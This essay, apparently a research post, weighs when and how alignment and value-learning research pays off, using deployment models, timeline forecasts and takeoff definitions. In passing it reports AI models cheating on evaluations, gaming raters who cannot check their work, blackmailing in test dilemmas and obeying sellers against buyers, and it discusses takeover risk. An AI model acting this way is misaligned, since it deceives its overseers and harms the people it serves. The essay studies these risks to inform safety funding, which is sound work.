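In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano pointed out that Critch's claim about faster deployment seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. If they do, better research brings the release date forward but doesn't make the released system more reliable. The two were discussing robustness, such as whether a car trained on dry roads can cope with rain, but Critch had given much the same reason for his low opinion of preference learning.

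Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. A company might release a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total. Research on reliability would then lead the company to release a system that was somewhat more reliable and somewhat slower.

Suppose a system's reliability grows by *a* points a year, its other qualities grow by *b* points a year, and a research result adds *k* points to reliability.

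1. If the company waits for a fixed level of reliability, the research saves it the time that *k* points would have taken. It deploys *k*/*a* years earlier, at the same reliability.
2. If the company waits for a total, that total grows by *a* + *b* points a year. The research brings deployment forward by *k*/(*a* + *b*) years.
3. In the second case, the system has the *k* extra points from research but misses the ordinary growth in reliability during the time saved, which is *a* × *k*/(*a* + *b*). So its reliability at deployment is higher by

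   *k* − *a* × *k*/(*a* + *b*) = *k* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Let *a* and *b* both be 5, and let the research add 10 points of reliability. A company that requires a fixed level of reliability deploys two years earlier, with no extra reliability. A company that requires a fixed total of reliability and other qualities deploys one year earlier, with 5 extra points of reliability. Its system's other qualities are 5 points lower than they would have been without the research, which could also make the system less dangerous.

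Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming a fixed level. He thought reliability mattered so much in decisions about real-world technology that treating it as the only factor was roughly right. Neither he nor Christiano offered data.

"Dominant" leaves room for positions between the two. Suppose a company counts each point of reliability *w* times as heavily as a point of anything else. The research then brings deployment forward by *w* × *k*/(*w* × *a* + *b*) years and raises reliability at deployment by *k* × *b*/(*w* × *a* + *b*). With the same numbers as before:

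| Weight on reliability | Deployment comes earlier by | Extra reliability at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 5 points |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 2.5 points |
| 9 | 1.8 years | 1 point |
| Nothing else counts | 2 years | 0 points |

Christiano's example is the first row and Critch's assumption is the last. How much of the gain a company keeps also depends on how fast other qualities improve. If they grow by 45 points a year instead of 5, a company with a weight of 9 still keeps half the gain.

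The research is good on balance only if the extra reliability is worth more than the preparation time society loses. It gains *b* points of reliability for every *w* years lost. With a weight of 1, the research is worth having if 5 points of reliability at deployment are worth more than one year of preparation, and with a weight of 9, those 5 points have to be worth more than nine years. A bigger breakthrough increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether the research is good on balance.

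Critch gave a reason to doubt that modest gains in reliability are worth much. Suppose a million operations involving AI, such as a company deploying a system somewhere new, could each lead to catastrophe. Critch calculated that people would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, on average, to be just 55% sure that all of them are safe. Raising the safety of each operation from 99.9% to 99.99% would help customers a great deal, but a catastrophe would remain almost certain over a million independent operations. This argument applies only if ordinary operations carry such risks. If the danger is concentrated in a few systems, a tenfold improvement matters much more.

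### Reliability that companies don't measure

Recent releases fit Christiano's rule better. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR had detected a high rate of cheating in it. A fixed standard could explain this only if it were low or did not cover cheating. Critch's rule is probably more accurate for self-driving cars and medical devices, because a regulator can refuse to approve them.

But both rules concern reliability as the company measures it, and this matters more to a funder than which rule applies. Suppose researchers make a system less likely to misbehave when nobody is checking, and the company has no test for that. The company sees no improvement, so it deploys on the original date and none of the safety gain is lost.

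Research can also make a system less reliable when it is deployed. If it makes the system look 10 points more reliable without improving its behavior in the situations that matter, a company that deploys at a fixed level of apparent reliability will do so two years early. The system's actual reliability at deployment will then be 10 points lower than it would have been, because it missed two years of improvement. A reward model fitted to raters who can't check the work could have this effect, since it trains a system to produce answers that look right to them.

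So Critch's objection is strongest against research on failures that companies already measure and customers notice. It is weak against research on judging work that people can't check, unless companies use the results to test systems before release and then deploy sooner because their systems pass. Even then, the test would have made the released systems safer than the untested ones companies would otherwise have released.

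Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI range from days to months, so its history doesn't settle how much sooner better preference learning brings AI.

### Meeting demands from governments and the public

Critch valued research that prepares for governance demands, his term for social and political pressure on companies to do things like make AI fair or keep it from causing human extinction. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily if they are one year away or already exist. Critch considered such preparation the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. He credited work on fairness and interpretability with answering existing demands, and work on social choice with answering a future one.

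Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that by this standard preference learning deserved more credit. Most demands, he expected, would ask companies to give their systems some property that people can name but can't define precisely, such as fairness. Engineers could respond in three steps:

1. Work out which behaviour has the property and which doesn't.
2. Find a training signal that rewards the right behaviour, using demonstrations, comparisons or corrections.
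3. Use robustness research to make the behaviour hold in every situation.

Shah called the second step the specification problem. He thought four of the six papers Critch had listed as good examples of preference learning were clearly about it. He was less excited about one he had co-written, on learning people's biases, because it had less to do with training signals. He expected the approach to work within a decade for goals such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

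Under Shah's argument, the fixed level could also move. If research adds 10 points of reliability and a regulator responds by requiring 10 more, the company deploys on the original date and the public gets the full benefit. Another commenter, Nisan, similarly argued that better alignment methods might make it reasonable to demand that companies stop selling products that do things nobody wants. Nisan would have agreed with Critch if any product that passed a company's internal review and didn't immediately attract lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world, but didn't believe alignment was that easy.

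Regulation depends only partly on better methods. A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment maker pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without any new technology. Daniel Filan added that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies capture their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands.

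### Whether aligned systems add up to a safe society

Critch did not answer Shah in the thread, but his replies to Christiano indicate where he and Shah would disagree. Christiano had set out the usual argument for alignment work. AI systems might try to do things no one wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to let that happen. Christiano asked which step Critch rejected.

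Christiano also thought that methods for aligning a system with one person would help groups, because firms and governments could use them too, and systems that represent individuals could deal with one another in markets and democracies. Critch had worried that using aligned AI to protect the world amounted to taking it over. Christiano replied that such systems might simply help people negotiate and draft agreements.

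Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's power to act doesn't make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted systems built to fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see how they worked and tell that they were beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. He thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than misalignment between a system and its users or creators.

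This answers only part of Shah's argument. Training on examples can make a system treat outsiders fairly, but it may not let outsiders verify that it does. The experiments in which AI models sold harmful products give some support to both Critch and Shah. Most of the models obeyed the seller against the buyer's interests, as Critch would expect of systems that serve whoever deploys them. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such conflicts, which is close to what Shah proposed.

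Shah thought the core disagreement was about how large different risks were. He estimated a 10% chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment if people concerned about the long-term future did no extra work, and said the chance was that low mainly because companies already had strong incentives to avoid such a failure. So he may have agreed with Critch about incentives, but he was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would handle the other risks.

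Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, said researchers should work on aligning AI with society as a whole if others will align individual systems with their users in time. They should work on individual systems first if the larger problem becomes easy once those systems are aligned, or can't move forward until they are. She was less convinced than Critch that society should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments. The choice of field also depends on how bad the future would be if AI served only a small elite.

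### Critch's forecasts in 2026

Critch predicted that preference learning and alignment would take off in the 2020s and 2030s, as deep learning had in the 2010s. ChatGPT came out two years later, and reward models became a busy field of research. He was right that preference learning would attract plenty of people and money.

Critch's neglect score could plausibly fall from 1 to 0 by 2030 for the kind of preference learning that sells products, but I see no reason to expect this for value learning as a whole. The score measures progress against need, so it depends on what the field is supposed to achieve, and Critch was judging methods for modelling one user at a time. The assistants tested on *ACCORD* usually failed to satisfy all of a simulated traveller's wishes, and ambitious value learning has hardly begun.

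His forecast for robustness looks too optimistic. He expected neglect to fall from 3 to 1 because no company would ignore whether its products worked in new conditions. Companies haven't ignored it, but in December 2026 Lindsey still found that alignment training often generalises poorly. Christiano thought many people expected much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad during training. The Claude 4 models' blackmail in fictional dilemmas fits that description, because anyone reading the transcripts could see what was wrong, but Anthropic's training hadn't covered such situations.

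Among the fields he rated highly, Critch expected interpretability to improve the most, with its neglect score falling from 6 to 2. He told the Future of Life Institute that companies weren't yet advertising for "transparency engineers", but that people who entered the field then would be in high demand within ten years. Anthropic's interpretability team partly fits this forecast. Critch thought demand would come from engineers who needed to understand their systems to ship the next product, whereas the team's recent priorities mostly concern alignment.

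He expected much slower progress in social choice, from 5 to 4, and the little evidence available supports this. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2026 that implementations of value learning, as it defines the term, remained scarce. The evidence on fairness is mixed. AI companies' technical documents consistently cover discrimination, but research interest in the biases of models already in use has declined.

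By 2024 Critch thought the slower fields had little time left to catch up. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave an 80% chance that someone would develop AGI before the end of 2029.

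## How short timelines change the value of alignment work

Critch's 80% was a forecast of when AGI will arrive. To judge premise 3, a funder also needs to know when mainstream researchers will solve the problem she cares about, because the premise depends on which comes first. Short timelines give those researchers less time, so the premise is less likely to hold. That can make alignment work more valuable, or less valuable if the solution was going to arrive ten years too late, since one more researcher can't do much to close a gap that large.

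### A race between two dates

Suppose mainstream research would solve a given problem in value learning on date S, and people need the solution by date D because somebody is about to build a system that would be dangerous without it. An alignment researcher who brings the solution forward by *d* years changes whether it arrives in time only if S is less than *d* years after D. If S is before D, people would have had the solution in time without her, and if S is more than *d* years after D, the solution is still late.

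Nobody knows either date, so suppose that the gap S − D follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, and that *d* is half a year. Both numbers are invented. Then

increase in the chance of success = Φ((0.5 − *m*)/3) − Φ(−*m*/3)

where *m* is the average gap in years and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two dates are level on average, *m* is 0. The first term is then Φ(0.17), or 56.6%, and the second is 50%, so her work adds 6.6 percentage points.

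| Mainstream research is, on average | Chance that it is in time without her | Increase from her half-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years early | 97.7% | 0.8 points |
| 3 years early | 84.1% | 3.7 points |
| Level with the deadline | 50% | 6.6 points |
| 3 years late | 15.9% | 4.4 points |
| 6 years late | 2.3% | 1.1 points |

If dangerous AI turns out to be three years closer than everyone thought, and mainstream research goes no faster, every problem moves down one row. Work on a problem that companies were going to solve with time to spare becomes almost five times as valuable, rising from 0.8 points to 3.7. Work on a problem that was already going to be solved three years too late loses three-quarters of its value.

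The size of *d* matters as much as the row. One more researcher might save two or three weeks on a problem that hundreds of people already work on, but a year on a problem that only four people work on. Saving two and a half weeks on a problem level with its deadline adds 0.6 points, while saving a year on a problem six years late adds 2.5. So a neglected problem can be the better choice even when it looks nearly hopeless.

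In the model, a late solution has no value. This is about right if the failure is a permanent loss of control, but it undervalues late solutions to failures that people can survive and learn from.

### When investment moves both dates

Timelines often shorten because companies spend more on AI, and some of that money pays for value learning. The next table shows three ways a spending boom could affect the two dates, for a problem that mainstream research would have solved three years early and for one solved three years late.

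| Effect of the boom | Increase from her half-year, if mainstream research was 3 years early | The same, if it was 3 years late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No boom | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Both dates come 4 years sooner | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |
| D comes 4 years sooner, S only 1 | 6.6 points | 1.1 points |
| S comes 4 years sooner, D only 1 | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |

The two dates move together most closely when the same training makes a system both more capable and better at the task in question. The clearest case is understanding what people ordinarily mean, which language models learn from the same human text that makes them useful. In its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the current way of building AI might be unusually safe, because models that understand human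 values deeply are relatively easy to train to act on them. It would be much harder to teach human goals to a system that had learned only to win strategy games such as StarCraft. AI will probably come from the current approach if it arrives soon, but may not if it arrives in 2045.

The argument depends heavily on the qualifier "relatively easy." Kutasov and colleagues found that the training that kept Claude well behaved in chats did not carry over well when Claude acted as an agent. Forethought still expects the overall risk of an AI takeover to be higher on short timelines.

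S moves more than D for failures that customers complain about and companies can fix with more product work. A company can collect more ratings or store each traveller's preferences, and neither brings dangerous AI much closer. A boom therefore makes premise 3 more likely to be true for this kind of value learning, and leaves alignment researchers with less to add.

D probably moves more than S for the problems of judging work that people can't check and telling whether a system is only pleasing its grader. Companies can make models more capable by training them on tasks that a program can score, but that doesn't give them a score for the remaining tasks. Christiano told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people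 control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. If mainstream research on these problems was already going to be late, a boom makes the world more dangerous and half a year of extra research less likely to save it.

### Ord on what to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do her work anyway. She could have chosen better if she had waited. Ord called this nearsightedness, because the details of a distant threat are hard to make out. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

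Against this he set four reasons to start early:

- Course setting means working out which direction to go in. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement includes education and better organisation, which pay off for longer if they come first.
- Growth means using work now to get more work later, through investment or recruitment. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting early on could well yield a hundred hours of later work.
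- Serial depth is the number of steps that people must finish one after another. Builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth storey before its ninth, however many of them there are.

He was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He advised people to spend the next decade mostly on the first three and to leave most direct research until later. At the time, 174 surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI.

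Ord made an exception for early research that would give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. Christiano's reason for building RLHF early was similar. In the deadline model, this kind of research has a large *d* because it brings S forward by getting other people to work on the problem.

Ord's advice depended on dangerous AI being many years away. A researcher who expects it in 2028 has a good idea what kind of system it will be, so nearsightedness is a small problem for her, and students she recruits now won't finish their doctorates in time. She should probably do direct research. But that research may have too much serial depth to finish before then. If supervising work that people can't check takes four discoveries, each building on the last and taking a year, then doubling the number of people working on the first won't produce the fourth by 2028.

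Readers have since disagreed about whether people followed Ord's advice enough. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the Global Priorities Project version of his essay again twelve years later, one reader replied that the movement was still short of talent and influence and had repeatedly taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow.

### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for early AI

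A year later, Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt emphasized a different point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared work to prepare for human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work to prepare for it arriving in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone then considered the later arrival much more likely. But many people would have time to prepare for late AI, while only people already aware of the issue could prepare for early AI.

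Because a problem of unknown difficulty might need ten years of one person's work or ten thousand, he assumed the same diminishing returns as in the earlier calculation from head counts. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total, which here means all the work that people will do before the deadline. This gives

value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = A × B × C

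| Factor | What it compares | Median estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Likelihood of early AI against late AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| B | How well people can now aim work at early AI, against late AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| C | Total work done by the late deadline, against the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The estimates came from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked. The medians multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

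This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that all effort grows exponentially from what exists, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline. The comparison then depends on factor A and on how much work people had already done on each problem. The median for the second ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which favours late AI by about 1.5 to 1. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early AI, because swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer.

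*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that technical AI safety was growing by 21% a year. If the field had always grown at that rate and continued to, the total work done by the end of 2029 would be 8.4 times the work done in 2027, and the total by the end of 2039 would be 57 times. Under the first model, direct work for a 2029 deadline would then be worth doing even if that deadline were only about a seventh as likely as the later one.

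In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a unit of work always becomes more valuable as the deadline gets closer. In the deadline model, its value falls once the deadline is too close. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what people know. The deadline model's bell curve assumes that forecasters can predict to within a few years when mainstream research will succeed. This suits an engineering problem such as stopping reward models from favouring long answers. For eliciting latent knowledge, somebody could find the right idea soon or never, so Cotton-Barratt's assumption fits better and an early deadline is less of a reason to give up. He warned that his assumption about returns strongly influenced his results.

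### Forethought's reply

By 2026, people often argued that anyone worried about AI should concentrate on very short timelines, because fewer people would have time to help and the risk of takeover would be higher. Forethought accepted both points but thought the argument left out too much. Its note considers three scenarios, in which AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside their likelihood and compares their leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if that scenario comes true.

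Longer timelines give people time to build resources and learn more about the problem. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has funded much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other institutions would also have more time to respond, which would leave the community fewer good opportunities.

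Forethought makes the less familiar point that preventing a takeover does more good if people then make a better future. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the chance that humanity gets past four further obstacles if it avoids an AI takeover. Mia's figures for two of the scenarios are below. Each figure assumes success in the rows above it.

| Obstacle | Chance of avoiding it, 2027 | Chance of avoiding it, 2035 |
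| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% | 80% |
| Another catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% |
| Too few people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% |
| People fail to reflect well or to combine their values | 50% | 55% |
| All four | 21% | 27% |

By Mia's estimates, avoiding a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Will's estimates were much lower overall but gave a similar ratio, with avoiding a takeover worth 54% more in 2035. So cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected China to have more influence by then. Forethought didn't put much weight on the exact figures, and said the ranking could easily have been different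 if they had made the estimates on another day.

It concluded that researchers who already know the subject and can start at once should focus on shorter timelines. It concluded that funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because if AI arrives in 2027, people will be the scarce resource and nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time left.

The last two obstacles in the table overlap with ambitious value learning, since they concern what people would want after reflection and how to combine the wishes of many. Forethought separated work on how good the future is from work on whether AI takes over, and tentatively recommended aiming the first kind at timelines of more than ten years. Which kind of value learning to prioritize therefore depends partly on timelines. A researcher who expects AI in 2045 rather than 2027 has more reason to study whose values it should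 serve and less reason to study how to supervise it.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasts of D changed a great deal in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

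On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

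Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They also report that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

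Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then explained his second thoughts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He pointed out that the evidence is about automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, because it may need data that nobody can collect quickly. He also thought Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain roughly as much of the speed-up as AI assistance. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies work goes about 1.3 times as fast, far below the 7 times he had used in his earlier calculation.

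Other forecasters moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself very rapidly over the next three years without needing more chips. Ord, writing in March before METR's assessment, argued in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should have a narrow forecast when experts are this divided.

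| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if developers don't slow down |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |
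| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress | Median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

Recent forecasting records give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But these were predictions of steady improvement, so they are little evidence of who is right about whether progress will suddenly accelerate.

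The table also mixes different milestones, and the right one depends on the problem. Companies need a way to check AI systems' work before handing their research over to those systems, so D for that problem could fall in 2027. Rules for combining many people's wishes become urgent when governments and companies let AI systems make large decisions for everyone, which could happen later. A funder who uses one date for all of value learning will misjudge the deadline for at least one of these problems.

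### Choosing work when the date is uncertain

*Broad Timelines* tests the common fear that long projects are a waste of time. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book would keep 80% of the value it would have if he ignored timelines. Safety work is also more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that helps immediately. Taking both into account, he guessed that about half of the five-to-ten-year projects that had looked like a person's best option would still be the best option. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, that share would be far lower.

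In the deadline model, the value of her work also depends less on timelines when uncertainty is broad. If the gap between S and D has a standard deviation of 8 years instead of 3, the half-year she saves adds 1.8 percentage points when mainstream research is on average six years early, 2.5 when it is on time and 1.9 when it is six years late. Someone that unsure should pay less attention to timelines and more to how many months her work would save. Uncertainty about when AI arrives partly cancels out if faster AI progress brings both dates forward, so the gap should be easier to forecast for problems where progress follows capability. The spread should be wide for problems that depend on an unpredictable insight.

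Suppose a funder can bring either of two solutions forward by half a year and considers only two deadlines, 2027 and 2035. Mainstream research would produce the first solution in 2028 on average and the second in 2033, each with the original standard deviation of 3 years.

| Deadline | Increase from the first project | Increase from the second project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 6.4 points | 1.1 points |
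| 2035 | 0.4 points | 5.0 points |

If she thinks the two deadlines are equally likely, the first project averages 3.4 points and the second 3.0. If she gives 2027 only a 20% chance, the first averages 1.6 and the second 4.2. The first project becomes the better choice once she gives 2027 more than a 46% chance. If she also accepts Forethought's estimate that success in 2035 is worth 30–50% more, that threshold rises to 53–57%. These forecasters disagree enough that her choice could depend on whose forecast she accepts.

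Hardly any research that begins in December 2026 will save half a year by the end of 2027, so the first project must already be nearly ready. Relatedly, Mowshowitz says that any plan should not assume there will be time after 2027, and should not fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

People can also try to delay D. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause or a deliberately slower pace, followed by an international agreement. In the deadline model, if a problem is expected to be solved three years after D, delaying D by three years raises the chance of solving it in time from 15.9% to 50%, a gain of 34 percentage points. Half a year of extra research adds 4.4 points without the delay and 6.6 points with it. The gain from a pause would be smaller if it also slowed the mainstream research that was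 going to solve the problem, which might happen if companies stopped training the models their researchers need to study.

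## Fast takeoff and AI systems that do the research

Someone could correctly predict when human-level AI will arrive and still be badly wrong about what happens in the following year. Companies usually fix failures after seeing them, so mainstream research on value learning needs a period when AI systems are capable enough to fail in instructive ways but too weak for those failures to be fatal. The length of that period depends on the speed of takeoff, and people use "fast takeoff" to mean several different things.

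### What counts as fast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes these categories alongside Christiano's 2018 measure, which people can check against economic statistics. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

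"Slow" is misleading here, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which would double it in about 23 years.

Suppose AI can replace human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and human output grows by 2% a year. The next table shows when the first one-year doubling starts and how much the whole economy grew over the four years before it.

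| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Economy's growth over the previous four years | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 98% of human output | 2.1 times | Slow |
| 5 | 33% of human output | 1.4 times | Fast |
| 10 | 12% of human output | 1.2 times | Fast |

The boundary in this example is about 3.1. AI output could therefore triple every year, growing from about 1% of human output to more than 100% within five years, and Christiano would still call it a slow takeoff.

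Gleave told AI Impacts that a fast takeoff would mean output doubling in six months before it had doubled in 24 months, and said he was probably mangling Christiano's definition. Christiano's periods are twice as long, one year and four years, so a takeoff can be fast under one definition and slow under the other. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year, then doubles in a year, then doubles again in six months. This is fast under Christiano's definition, because no four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, but slow under Gleave's, because the economy had already doubled within 24 months before the six-month doubling.

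A fast takeoff would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the Industrial Revolution did not qualify. The records for the two early periods are sparse.

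Neither version requires a sudden jump in capability, though many people picture one. In such a jump, a company's best system might be below human level on Monday and far smarter than any person a week later. Gleave considered a jump extremely unlikely but thought very fast exponential growth was plausible. Fast but continuous growth would give developers intermediate systems to learn from, if only briefly, whereas a jump would not.

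Economic output also may not reflect what matters for safety. A company that used its AI mainly to build better AI could produce a dangerous system while the rest of the economy was still growing at 3% a year.

### What the optimists of 2019 assumed

Bergal and her colleagues at AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI, including Gleave, Shah, Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. All of them seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah and Christiano relied on this expectation the most.

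In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah estimated a very roughly 90% chance that AI would not drive humanity extinct by working against it, even if people worried about the long-term future did nothing more. His biggest reason was that he expected progress to be gradual, so AI systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would fix the underlying problems instead of patching over them. As an example, he cited the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems treated some groups badly. But if a system went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more. He had little confidence in that figure because he couldn't picture such a world.

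These two numbers imply that Rohin Shah thought a jump was at most about 14% likely. That is 10% ÷ 70%, which assumes jumps accounted for his entire 10% risk. Someone who shared his other views but thought a jump was as likely as not would have to put the risk at 35% or higher. In his newsletter summary of the interviews, Shah wrote that most of his reasons for optimism would be quite weak after a jump, including his expectations that problems would show up in advance and that more capable systems would be easier to interpret.

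Christiano was optimistic because he saw several separate chances for things to turn out well, which he called saving throws. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he told AI Impacts that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation. One way to get a number like his is to combine two of his estimates with two invented figures. He gave odds of about two to one that there was a real problem to solve, and at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve it on paper in advance.

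| What has to go wrong | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| There is a real problem | 2/3 |
| Nobody solves it on paper in advance | 2/3 |
| Trial and error fails too | 1/2 |
| People build the dangerous system anyway | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/9, or 11% |

If takeoff leaves no time for trial and error, the third chance rises to 100% and the total doubles to 22%. If people also have no time to agree to hold back, the total doubles again to 44%. Christiano warned that his numbers were "very made up" and that the saving throws are related, since a society that handles one badly will probably handle others badly too. He still thought alignment work was worth the effort, because a thousand people working for 20 years might halve the loss.

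In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, and compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to build a field to study nuclear war. People would know more if they waited, and the resources they saved could support more work later. But he accepted that early work would make sense if AI might appear in one place, all at once and beyond anyone's influence. Even if people expected this to take two centuries on average, there would be a half-percent chance of it happening each year, which he thought was high enough to act on. He considered this scenario unlikely because most innovation comes from an accumulation of small improvements. Even the performance of the best locomotive available improved fairly smoothly over time.

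Hanson also expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, which now looks much too long. So his rule that people should build a field shortly before they need it supports doing more alignment work in 2026.

Gleave's estimates give weaker support for leaving value learning to others than his remarks about commercial incentives might suggest. He gave about a 10% chance that safety was as hard as MIRI's researchers believed, a 20–30% chance that people would solve it by default unless they were completely careless, and the remaining 60–70% to cases where safety work might matter. He also put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without a separate safety movement. In his median case, the safety community would reduce that chance to 30–40%, which suggests that he did not expect the problem to be solved without it.

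He attributed about 40% of his optimism to doubts about the arguments for AI risk, about 20% to the research community solving the problems naturally, and another 15–20% to people paying more attention as the problems got closer. So less than half of his optimism depended on the claim that others would do the work.

### Gleave's evidence, seven years later

Gleave told AI Impacts what would change his mind. By late 2026, most of that evidence points towards more risk.

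| Evidence | Direction | By late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speculative technical problems turn out to be real | Less safe | Partly |
| Arms-race dynamics | Less safe | Yes |
| A major catastrophe involving AI | Less safe, but it would also attract attention | No, though AI agents have broken into real systems |
| More solid arguments for AI risk | Less safe | Researchers still disagree |
| AI researchers take up relevant problems unprompted | Safer | Yes, mostly for narrow value learning |
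| AGI turns out to be further away | Safer | The opposite |

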